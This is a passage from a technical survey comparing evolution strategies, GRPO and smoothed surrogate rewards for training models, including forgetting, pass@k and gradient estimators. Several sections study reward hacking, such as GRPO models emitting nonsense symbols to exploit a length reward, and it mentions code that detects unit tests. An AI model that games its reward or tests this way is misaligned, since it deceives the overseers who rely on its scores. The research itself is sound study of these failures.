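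Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares answers within a group, using two questions for training and eight for testing. They generated 30 responses per prompt with both methods and trained each setting four times for 1,000 iterations. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over runs. The reward is rescaled so that 1 means the length is exactly right and 0 means it is 2,000 characters off. The divergence is the KL divergence from the original model.

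| Method | Reward | Divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

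GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Qiu and colleagues used ES without a KL penalty and saw no hacking. Rewards also varied much less between runs with ES than with GRPO. The forum post mentions "a couple of examples" of hacking under ES, which conflicts with the paper's account.

The comparison is fairly favourable to GRPO in one respect, because the figures leave out the models that hacked. With σ = 0.0015, ES has a divergence close to that of unpenalised GRPO, so it did not avoid hacking merely by leaving the model almost unchanged.

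But none of these models came close to the reward available from hacking. A score of 0.889 means that responses were still 222 characters off on average, though a few long responses could account for much of that. A model that answered all eight test questions with one meaningless character would score 0.999. We cannot tell from this experiment whether ES would have reached that reward with more training.

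Eight runs is also a small sample. If ES hacked the reward in a quarter of runs, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing no hacking in eight independent runs. The two methods differed in decoding as well as in where they averaged. GRPO sampled its tokens, so it could produce a nonsense symbol by chance and then reinforce it. ES used greedy decoding, so a perturbed copy would produce nonsense only if nonsense had become its most probable continuation. Running ES with sampled tokens would help separate the effect of decoding from the effect of where the reward is averaged.

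The experiment shows that ES can improve an easily hacked reward without a KL penalty in a setting where GRPO sometimes fails. It is much weaker evidence about hacks that take skill, such as writing code that detects a unit test. Such hacks may persist across many neighbouring models, as skills usually do.

### Accuracy compared with GRPO

Qiu and colleagues also tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained seven models on 200 problems and tested them on 2,000 others, giving each method the same number of evaluated samples.

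On the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, the first version of the paper reported 14.4% for ES and at most 0.5% for GRPO. It concluded that ES could draw out reasoning from a model too weak for reinforcement learning. The February 2026 version added GRPO runs with a different software library, and these reached 13.0%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, reached 13.5%. Most of the original gap therefore came from the GRPO implementation.

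ES still has the highest accuracy on all seven models in the later version. Its lead over the best alternative ranges from 0.9 percentage points on the smallest model to 16.7 on the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over the seven models, ES improved accuracy by 36.4 points. The best GRPO setting in the first version improved it by 21.4 points, and Dr. GRPO in the later version improved it by 29.1. The stronger baseline cut ES's average lead from 15 points to about 7.

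Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found the opposite ranking. They used the ES code from Qiu and colleagues on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, GRPO scored 56.4% and ES 53.0% with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. With a Llama model of one billion, GRPO scored 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Most of the other gaps were no more than three to four points. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues suggest that differences in GRPO code, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement.

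In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 updates, ES was ahead of GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 updates, it was behind on chemistry, at 68.1% against 74.9%. Together, these results make ES a credible competitor to GRPO, though which method ranks higher depends on the model, the code and the length of training.

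### Forgetting and the size of the update

A low divergence on the conciseness task suggested that ES preserves the original model's abilities. Abdi and colleagues tested this by training the Qwen model on Countdown with ES while tracking its accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when the model was trained with GRPO instead.

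Hoy and colleagues found a milder and more mixed pattern when they trained on their four tasks in sequence. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO.

They also measured how much each stage of training changed the model's outputs on the other tasks. After Countdown training, the divergence on Countdown was lower for ES than for GRPO (0.21 against 0.38), in line with the conciseness result. Across the whole sequence, though, the average change on other tasks was 53% as large as the change on the trained task under ES, and 23% under GRPO. These ratios varied widely between runs. Qiu and colleagues measured divergence only on short questions like those used in training, so they could not have detected changes on other tasks.

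The two methods also change the parameters very differently. After training on Countdown, the ES update had a length of 87 and the GRPO update had a length of 1, where length is the square root of the sum of squared parameter changes. The two updates were almost perpendicular. Yet models on the straight line between the two trained models performed about as well as the trained models themselves.

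Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in a space of billions of parameters barely affect the reward. Along those directions, the scores carry no information, and the weighted average of 30 random perturbations is just a smaller random perturbation. If d is the number of parameters and T the number of updates, the accumulated squared length is about

α²Td / N

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula predicts a length of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement was noise, with a small component that improved performance on the task. Using more copies would reduce the drift, but each update would take more computation.

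Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that large drift does not have to cause forgetting. Their ES updates were 41 to 44 times longer than their GRPO updates. They could undo most of the individual parameter changes, starting with the smallest, before accuracy on the trained task fell noticeably. Their ES models generally kept their performance on tasks outside the training set.

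Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier finding of catastrophic forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. This is plausible, since Abdi's and Hoy's groups both used only 200 prompts per task. But GRPO trained on the same prompts and forgot less, so the explanation requires that a small training set harm ES more than GRPO. Stopping early seems to help whether or not the explanation is right. In the sequential experiments, 300 ES updates per task badly damaged performance on earlier tasks, while 100 mostly preserved it.

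### Finding a correct answer in several attempts

ES has a more consistent advantage when a model gets several attempts at a problem. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first model has a higher pass@1 (50% against 40%). With 16 attempts it still scores 50%, but the second model scores over 99.9%.

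Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO using the same amount of compute. They trained the first three models in the table on school mathematics, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks. They trained the last model on harder mathematics, and its scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell lists the scores for the original model, GRPO and ES, in that order.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
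|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO has the best pass@1 in every row, and ES has the best pass@32. Some of the gains from ES are tiny, and it lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's pass@1. Training the last model with ES for the first half and GRPO for the second gave a pass@1 of 52.3% and a pass@32 of 79.2%, which kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1.

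*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Several of the researchers also worked on the original ES paper. On school mathematics, ES usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more. On a set of olympiad problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with ES solved 56 that the original model had missed and failed 15 that it had solved. The reinforcement-learning model gained 33 and lost 49, but it came from another research group, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

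Hayes and colleagues attribute the broader coverage to averaging over neighbouring models. Ba and colleagues prove part of this for the perturbed copies. If two copies solve a problem with probabilities of 90% and 10%, one attempt from each gives at least one success 91% of the time. Two attempts from a single model with the same average success rate of 50% give at least one success 75% of the time. However, a developer deploys the central model. The proof that this model also has the benefit assumes that its success rates stay close to those of a mixture of the copies weighted towards the high scorers.

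## How a smoothed reward misleads when it is too wide or too narrow

Evolution strategies add random noise to a model's parameters and leave the test unchanged, whereas a smoothed surrogate smooths the test itself, so someone has to choose the smoothing width. If the width is too large, the surrogate can score a worse model above a better one. If it is too small, the surrogate has almost no slope at most samples and an extremely steep slope at the few others.

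### A wide surrogate can rank models wrongly

Suppose an output x passes the test if x ≥ 0, and the surrogate is the sigmoid S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/w)) with smoothing width w. Model A always outputs 0.1, so it always passes. Model B outputs 5 with probability 0.8 and −5 otherwise, so it passes 80% of the time. With w = 1, the average surrogate score is 0.525 for A and 0.796 for B.

A scores lower because it passes by a small margin. The test ignores margins, but the wide sigmoid gives an output of 0.1 just over half credit and an output of 5 nearly full credit. When w is very large, the sigmoid is almost a straight line over the range of outputs, so the ranking depends on each model's mean output, which is 0.1 for A and 3 for B.

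Suppose training can mix the two models, using B for a fraction q of outputs. The surrogate score is then 0.525 + 0.271q, and the pass probability is 1 − 0.2q. Gradient ascent on the surrogate increases q to 1, so the pass rate falls from 100% to 80% while the score rises. Surrogate overfitting can therefore occur without noise or a learned reward model.

The table shows both scores at several widths, along with the slope of the surrogate at B's failing output.

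| Width w | Score of A | Score of B | Slope at x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.502 | 0.573 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.0066 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.800 | 2 × 10^−21 |
| 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7 × 10^−43 |
| The test itself | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0 |

The surrogate ranks A and B correctly only when w is below about 0.07. More generally, suppose A always passes by a margin m, while B passes a fraction p of the time, with a wide margin whether it passes or fails. The surrogate then ranks A first only if w < m / ln(p/(1 − p)). If B passed 99% of the time instead of 80%, the limit on w would drop from 0.072 to 0.022.

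The ranking goes wrong only when there is a trade-off. A model that always output 5 would score higher than both A and B at any width, and it would always pass. In the threshold example, where training can only shift a bell curve, a shift to the right raises both the surrogate and the pass probability. But trade-offs arise all the time in large models, because the same parameters serve many prompts. A wide surrogate can reward pushing safe passes further past the threshold even if some narrow passes become failures.

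Partial credit can cause a similar problem in text. *What Broke & Why* describes a reward that added points for desirable behaviour to points for correctness. Wrong answers could still earn the behaviour points, and at step 1302 the model began producing such answers. The book's remedy multiplies the behaviour points by f1·σ(f1), where f1 measures correctness and σ is the sigmoid. The book describes this factor as near zero for wrong answers. If f1 runs from 0 to 1, however, the factor is 0.31 for a half-right answer and 0.73 for a fully right one, so a half-right answer earns 43% as much as a fully right one for the same behaviour.

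### What a narrow surrogate loses

When a surrogate rises from 0 to 1, the area under its slope is always 1, so making it steeper near the threshold makes it flatter elsewhere. At any width that ranks A above B, the slope at B's failing output is at most about 10^−29, so no width both ranks the two models correctly and gives B a usable signal for correcting its failures. In the threshold example, where the mean output is −1, a sigmoid with w = 0.01 has a slope of about 4 × 10^−42 at that output, which is smaller than 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision.

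For any one failing output, an intermediate width gives the largest slope. At x = −1, the sigmoid's slope peaks at 0.22 when w is about 0.65. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) reports the same pattern in a differentiable version of the games console, where a sigmoid controlled whether an invader appeared on the left or the right of the screen. Of the three sharpness settings 2, 6 and 20, the middle one produced the largest gradient. The largest gradients at 2 and 20 were 53% and 15% of that size.

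The right width also depends on the units. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses sigmoids to decide whether a simulated robot has met a condition. It measures lengths in centimetres, so most of a standard sigmoid's transition happens within about 10 cm, which suited the tasks. In metres, the same formula would spread the transition over about 10 m. The paper warns that a steeper slope can destabilise training near the boundary and slow it elsewhere, while a shallower one can interfere with correctness. It recommends using knowledge of the task to choose the slope.

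Changing the surrogate's shape helps only partly. *AlignPre* (2026) trains a model for short-range rainfall forecasts, which are scored on whether predicted rain at a pixel reaches a threshold. An ordinary sigmoid is steepest exactly at the threshold. *AlignPre* squares the remaining error, which for a missed rain event moves the strongest gradient to 0.69 sigmoid widths below the threshold. The gradient also fades faster once the forecast is right, so more of the training signal comes from misses. However, a forecast many widths too low still gets almost no gradient.

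A surrogate can have its maximum in the right place and still be hard to maximise by gradient ascent. *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) examines when maximising a surrogate leads to the best rule for choosing patients' treatments. Its smooth surrogates still have plateaus away from the best rule, and the gradient vanishes on these plateaus.

Narrow surrogates also produce very noisy gradients. The next table uses the threshold example again, with the test replaced by straight ramps of different widths. The true slope is 0.242.

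| Ramp width | Average pathwise estimate | Standard deviation, one sample | Batches of 100 with no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.239 | 0.25 | almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.242 | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.242 | 3.5 | 62% |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 15.6 | 98% |

With a width of 0.001, the smoothed reward has a nonzero slope only for samples within 0.0005 of the threshold. About 98% of batches contain no such sample, so their gradient estimate is zero. A batch with one such sample gives an estimate of 10, which is 41 times too large. These errors average out, but matching the precision of the score-function estimate with a baseline would take about 1,000 times as many samples.

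The two estimates are equally noisy at a ramp width of about 0.8. At narrower widths, scoring the samples with the real test would be better. This threshold is smaller when outputs consist of many numbers, because the score-function estimate is then noisier.

The wide ramp is less reliable than the first row of the table suggests, because at θ = −1 its errors on the two sides of the threshold happen to cancel almost exactly. With the mean at −2, the true slope is 0.054, but the ramp of width 2 gives 0.079, which is 46% too high.

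### Empirical bias

Suh and colleagues studied this problem in robot control, where contact and friction cause jumps. Their counterexample uses a step function, for which every sampled slope is zero. A ramp approaches this step function as it gets narrower.

Many physics simulators replace jumps with steep continuous functions. In the usual model of friction, for example, the force changes abruptly when sliding reverses direction. A simulator can spread this change over a small range of speeds, and a smaller range is more realistic. With the jump removed, the pathwise gradient is correct on average, but Suh and colleagues showed that an estimate from a finite batch can look precise and still be badly wrong, which they call *empirical bias*.

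Under their definition, with probability at least 1 − β, the estimate falls within a distance S of some typical value that is at least Δ away from the true average. The danger is greatest when β and S are small and Δ is large. For example, a quantity that equals 1,000 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise has an average of 1, but 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. For the ramp of width 0.001, β is 0.00024, Δ is 0.242 and S is zero.

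The estimator is right on average, so this is not bias in the usual statistical sense. Suh and colleagues prove that its true variance is at least roughly Δ²/β when β is small. That gives a variance of 242 for the narrow ramp, which agrees with the standard deviation of 15.6 in the table. But the variance measured within most batches is zero, as it is for the step function.

Pathwise gradients can also fail when there is no jump. In a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, the derivatives grow very large over many steps, as they did in DRaFT's long denoising chains. The variance of the score-function estimate does not depend on these derivatives, although it can grow with the number of time steps and the size of the action. In the double-pendulum experiment, the pathwise estimate became noisier than the score-function estimate as the simulation got longer.

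Suh and colleagues found that the choice of gradient can affect where training ends up as well as how long it takes. In one task, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Training with the pathwise gradient kept moving the ball toward a better hit until it missed the bar, and could not recover. The score-function gradient included the misses, so training settled at a safe distance from the edge.

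### Combining the two gradients

Suh and colleagues wanted to keep the precision of the pathwise gradient where the reward is smooth. Their estimator, the *alpha-order batched gradient* (AoBG), is a mixture:

gradient = α · pathwise + (1 − α) · score-function

An earlier approach chose α from the variances alone:

α = v0 / (v0 + v1)

where v0 is the measured variance of the score-function estimate and v1 that of the pathwise estimate. With the hard test in the threshold example, v1 is zero, so α is 1 and the mixture relies entirely on the wrong estimate.

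AoBG therefore limits α. Let B be the distance between the two estimates, δ the margin of error of the score-function estimate, and γ the error that the developer will tolerate. AoBG requires

δ + αB ≤ γ

Suppose the score-function estimate is 0.242 with a margin δ of 0.03, the pathwise estimate is zero, and the tolerance γ is 0.1. Then α, the weight on the pathwise estimate, can be at most 0.29, and the mixture gives 0.172. This is still too low, but the error of 0.07 is within the tolerance. If δ is larger than γ, AoBG uses only the score-function estimate.

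The experiments supported choosing the gradient according to the task. The pathwise gradient did better than the score-function gradient when one block pushed another through a soft spring, but worse when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a friction task, the pathwise gradient improved performance faster at first, but performance soon deteriorated because the gradient did not account for an object sliding off a box. In a simulated tennis task, a 21-parameter controller trained with the pathwise gradient still missed many balls. AoBG succeeded in the friction and tennis tasks, slightly faster than the score-function gradient.

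### A simpler test, and tasks where noise matters more

Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2026 and confirmed that empirical bias can make variance-based mixing fail. But AoBG needed a different tolerance for each task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. It also worked poorly with small batches, because the margin of error is then wide and AoBG falls back on the score-function gradient when that gradient is noisiest.

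Their alternative, Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), checks whether the sampled slopes vary enough to explain the sampled rewards. It uses the variance-based mixture only if

v1 + margin ≥ 2(1 − c) · Var(R)/σ² − 2g²

Here v1 is again the measured variance of the pathwise gradient, g is the average of that gradient, Var(R) is the variance of the reward, and σ is the spread of the sampling noise. The margin allows for error in v1. The constant c sets how far the reward may depart from a quadratic. For an exact quadratic, the two sides are equal when c and the margin are zero.

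In the threshold example with the hard test, the rewards vary but the slopes are all zero, so the left side is zero. The variance of the reward is 0.133, which makes the right side 0.187 with c = 0.3. DDCG detects the problem and switches to the score-function gradient. With the ramp of width 2, the left side is 0.062 and the right side is slightly negative, so DDCG keeps the pathwise gradient in the mixture.

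With c fixed at 0.3, DDCG matched or improved on AoBG in the original tasks, and values of c from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well. DDCG also kept using the pathwise gradient in small batches where that gradient was helpful. In the stiff-spring task, both methods chose weights close to those based on variance alone, although Onoda and colleagues had expected empirical bias. They concluded that the stiff spring mainly made the gradient noisy.

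They then trained simulated robots on three standard tasks, CartPole, Ant and Hopper. Their method for these tasks, IVW-H, doesn't check for discontinuities. It uses many parallel simulations to choose a separate variance-based weight for each time step and each component of the robot's action. They made ground contact 10 times stiffer than usual in Ant and 50 times stiffer in Hopper. IVW-H gave the best results on both, while most methods did about equally well on CartPole. AoBG did no better than ordinary variance weighting, even after tuning.

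Onoda and colleagues conclude that controlling variance mattered more than correcting empirical bias on these tasks. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not run DDCG on these tasks and relied on AoBG's failure to help. The conclusion also may not extend to pass-or-fail rewards, which are flat almost everywhere, whereas even stiff contact produces a slope while the robot touches the ground. Variance weighting alone failed in their own tests with sharp jumps.

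### Learned rewards and rare comparisons

A learned surrogate can also be wrong because it was trained on too little data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example for reward models trained on preferences, with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The first option beats either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first and second options but only one of the first and third.

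With probability 0.27, the third option wins its only comparison. The usual training loss then keeps falling as the model raises the third option's reward above the losing option's, and it reaches its minimum only when the gap between them is infinite. A policy that maximises the learned reward always picks the third option, whose true reward is zero. The 1,000 other comparisons do not prevent this, because they contain no information about the third option.

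Stopping training early helps. After one training step from equal rewards, each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If the first option won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and lost its only comparison with the third, its total is 461 and the third option's is 1, so the first still ranks highest. Stopping early makes the reward model less accurate about how much better the first option is, but limits the weight it puts on the single comparison with the third.

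Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) tries to allow longer training. After each pass through the data, it moves every label part of the way toward the reward model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · predicted probability

β is the fraction of the way each label moves toward the model's prediction. For a pair with many comparisons, the model learns the difference before the labels change much. For a rare pair, the model learns slowly, so its prediction stays near 0.5 and the label moves toward 0.5 too, which keeps the rewards of the two options close. LaSRO collects new evaluations of the real reward to correct its surrogate, whereas IDS uses only the original data.

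Zhu and colleagues tested IDS on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and served as the true reward. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. When the researchers trained a small language model against them, the true reward declined within a few thousand steps, but it kept rising when they used reward models trained with IDS. The comparison isolates errors from limited data. Because the true reward was itself a neural network, the experiment does not show whether IDS would correct consistent mistakes in human judgements.

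### Surrogates that err on the safe side

The sigmoid can overstate performance as well as understate it. With w = 1, a model that always outputs −0.1 scores 0.475 although it never passes. A designer can avoid this by choosing a surrogate that is never higher than the real reward. The model's score is then a lower bound on its pass probability.

Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026), in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, apply this idea to public programmes. They want to treat as few people as possible while keeping the average outcome, such as school attendance, at or above a target T. A policy that misses the target incurs a penalty larger than the cost of treating everyone. This penalty is a step function, so they replace it with a curve that equals the full penalty up to T and falls smoothly to zero at T + w.

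Every policy that misses the target still receives the full penalty. If some policy reaches T + w, it receives no penalty and scores better than any policy that misses the target. The best policy under the surrogate therefore meets the real target, but it may waste resources by treating more people than necessary, because outcomes just above the target still incur part of the penalty.

Dal Torrione and colleagues also derive how the width should depend on N, the number of independent groups in the data. Under their assumptions, the extra cost from smoothing is at most proportional to w, and the error from estimating outcomes is at most proportional to 1/(w√N). Balancing the two gives a width proportional to N^(−1/4), so 16 times as many groups halves the width. They prove a better guarantee when some policy can comfortably exceed the target. The width then needs to be only a little larger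 than the error in the estimated outcome, which shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N.

The constants in these formulas can make the margins needlessly wide, so the width is chosen by testing policies on held-out data. In simulations, the resulting policies usually met the target. In data from a Colombian cash-transfer programme, they met it in most held-out parts or missed it narrowly.

This guarantee applies to a single average outcome for a whole policy. When each output is tested separately, a conservative surrogate can still rank models wrongly. Suppose the surrogate is zero up to x = 0 and rises linearly to 1 at x = 1. If model A scores 0.1 and model B scores 0.8, training would still choose B, even though A always passes and B's score guarantees only that it passes at least 80% of the time. The surrogate also has zero slope at every failing output.

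If the line continues below zero, failing outputs have a slope again, B scores −0.2, and A ranks first. But a few extreme failures can then outweigh many small ones. A model that outputs 1 90% of the time and −20 otherwise would score −1.1. A model that outputs 1 half the time and −0.1 otherwise would score 0.45, although it passes much less often.

Smoothing a limit can also keep a system from operating right at that limit. *Safety Game* (2025) selects responses from a language model subject to a cap on risk, and replaces the hard cap with a sigmoid penalty. Responses just below the cap are already penalized, and the penalty keeps rising as risk crosses the cap. However, a response exactly at the cap receives only half the maximum penalty, and one slightly above it receives only slightly more, so the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

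### Smoothing and small datasets

A smoothed objective can also generalise better than the exact one. Some of the evidence comes from speech recognition and machine translation before neural language models. In *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, Povey and Woodland (2002) trained speech recognisers with smoothed approximations to the error rates for sounds and words.

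Translation systems of that period scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features such as fluency and length, and output the candidate with the highest total. As with greedy decoding, the error therefore stayed constant as the weights changed, except for occasional jumps. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) worked with these jumps directly instead of smoothing the error. Along any straight line through the space of weights, a program can calculate every point where the chosen translations change and find exactly which interval has the lowest error. Och also tried a smoothed error and found that it "gives almost identical results".

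Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models*, obtained a larger benefit by changing the amount of smoothing during training. They treated the candidates' scores as probabilities and minimised the average error over candidates. To control the smoothing, they raised each probability to a power γ and rescaled them to add up to 1. Two candidates with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 51% and 49% at γ = 0.1, and 88% and 12% at γ = 5. As γ grows, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%, and the average error approaches the error of the system in actual use.

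Smith and Eisner began training with heavy smoothing and gradually reduced it. The early objective has fewer local optima, and the final one is close to the real error, so no single width has to serve both purposes. However, training can undo the smoothing by scaling the weights, since doubling γ and halving all the weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. They therefore controlled the entropy of the probabilities directly during most of training. A surrogate of fixed width has the same weakness if the model can change the scale of its outputs.

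They adjusted eight weights using 200 sentence pairs per language, chose the training settings on another 200, and tested the weights on 2,000. The table shows the BLEU scores (higher is better).

| Training objective | Finnish to English | French to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the best available translations | 5.02 | 5.31 | 7.43 |
| Exact error, using Och's method | 10.27 | 26.16 | 20.94 |
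| Average error, with gradually less smoothing | 16.43 | 27.31 | 21.30 |

All three improvements over the exact error were statistically significant, although the gain for German was small. The smoothed method did not always score better on the training sentences, so Smith and Eisner attribute its advantage to generalisation. The exact error depends only on the top candidate for each sentence, and with 200 sentences a few lucky choices can influence the weights. The average also depends on other good candidates. In a second task, analysing sentence grammar, the smoothed method was clearly better than the exact error for Slovenian but no better for Bulgarian or Dutch.

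These results support smoothing when data are scarce, but Smith and Eisner kept BLEU as the score instead of replacing it with a simpler differentiable one. They averaged it over the model's candidate translations, approximating the average because BLEU is computed over a whole collection of sentences. When they instead summed separate scores for each sentence, which was easier to calculate, the system did significantly worse on BLEU.

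## Does sampling overfit less when both methods use the same reward?

Maximising a surrogate with the wrong width can give poor results even if the method doesn't differentiate it. But Tighkhorshid and colleagues got better images from a policy gradient than from backpropagation when both used the same differentiable reward.

If the reward is differentiable and the outputs come from the same random sampler, the score-function and pathwise gradients have the same average. With enough samples and small enough steps, both methods would therefore update the model in the same way and overfit equally. Any advantage of sampling must come from noise in the gradient estimate, clipping, approximations in the backward pass, or how far training runs, rather than from the objective.

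Suppose a model answers two prompts and one parameter θ affects both answers. The outputs have means 1 − θ and 3 + 4θ, each with standard normal noise, and an output x passes if it is at least zero. At θ = 0, the average pass rate is 92.0%. The surrogate score rises linearly from 0 at x = −10 to 1 at x = 10. Its average increases by 0.075 per unit of θ, because the second output gains more than the first one loses. Differentiating the surrogate and sampling with it as the reward both give this gradient on average, so both methods raise θ. At θ = 1, the average surrogate score has risen from 0.600 to 0.675, but half the answers to the first prompt now fail and the average pass rate has fallen to 75.0%.

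At the same θ, the two methods have the same pass rate, but their gradient estimates differ in noise. The pathwise gradient is 0.075 for every sample, while the score-function estimate, with one output per prompt and the average score as a baseline, has a standard deviation of 0.146. A developer might use a smaller learning rate to cope with this noise. If that run had reached only θ = 0.25 when the budget ran out, its pass rate would be 88.7%, and sampling would seem to resist overfitting only because θ had not moved as far.

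If we instead score the samples with the real test, the slope at θ = 0 is −0.112, so training lowers θ until it settles near −0.23, where 93.6% of outputs pass.

### Noise, clipping and shortcuts

Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue that backpropagation follows the reward network's gradient exactly in every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the image. A policy gradient follows it only on average, smoothed by the sampling noise.

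A pathwise gradient, which backpropagates through the sampler, gets the same smoothing as a sampling-based estimate if both use the same noisy sampler. Suppose the reward is x plus a small ripple, 0.01·sin(1000x). Without noise, gradient ascent with small steps stops at a nearby peak of the ripple. If the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, the average slope is within 0.00004 of 1 everywhere, whichever method estimates it. The noise protects against the ripple, so backpropagation loses that protection only if it uses a deterministic sampler.

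Clipping limits each PPO update, but not the total change over many updates. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the score-function and pathwise gradient estimators on a simple problem, moving Gaussian distributions to maximise a known function. Clipping prevented catastrophic instability in the score-function method but did little to reduce its variance. The pathwise method was stable without clipping.

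Noise in the gradient estimate can also do harm. If an encoder reduces an image's 786,432 colour values to 1,000 numbers, there are at least 785,432 independent directions in which a small change to the image has no first-order effect on the reward. The reward's gradient has no component in those directions, but a random perturbation lies mostly in them. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, argue that noisy updates make a model drift in ways that the reward doesn't control. In their experiments, Flow-GRPO's images changed style during training, and some developed grid-like artefacts after long training.

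In practice, the two gradients often differ on average as well, because methods such as ReFL avoid the long denoising chain by scoring a prediction of the finished image. This prediction is an average of the images that could result, and its reward generally differs from the average reward of those images. For example, if a value is equally likely to end up as −1 or 1 and the reward is x², the predicted value is 0 and has a reward of 0, but both possible outcomes have a reward of 1.

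In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) show that many pathwise and score-function methods for image generators estimate the same target. The prediction shortcut makes the pathwise estimates severely biased at the noisiest denoising steps. The score-function estimates are correct on average but vary widely near the end of denoising. Lee and colleagues replaced the shortcut with reward gradients computed on finished images and gave more weight to the noisy steps. The reward then rose faster, with a competitive trade-off between reward and change to the model. They say their changes do not eliminate reward hacking.

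### The ReDiF comparison

ReDiF, a method from Tighkhorshid and colleagues, trains a fast image generator to reproduce the images of a slower one. Both generators start from the same noise, and the reward measures how similar their finished images are. One version of the reward uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Another averages the scores from CLIP and three other image networks.

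They tested ReDiF on two generators. For ImageNet-64, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel images, they reduced the denoising steps from 256 to 8. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they reduced them from 50 to 5 and used image captions from the COCO dataset as prompts.

ReDiF trains with PPO and, for comparison, also trains the same starting model by backpropagating the same reward, as DRaFT does. Both methods use the same batch size, training inputs and number of epochs. The table shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower FID is better, and the ± values are standard deviations over runs.

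| Dataset and reward | Before training | ReDiF | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 35.04 | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet-64, four networks | 35.04 | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, four networks | 31.45 | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

ReDiF has the lower FID in every row. With four networks on ImageNet-64, the gap of 1.16 is smaller than the variation between ReDiF runs, but the COCO gaps are several times that variation.

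With four networks on COCO, backpropagation had negligibly higher recall than ReDiF, at 0.191 against 0.190. Recall is a measure of diversity, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. Backpropagation also had higher density, a measure of realism, in that comparison, at 0.695 against 0.630, although the paper's text says ReDiF scored higher. ReDiF had better coverage, another measure of diversity, in all four comparisons.

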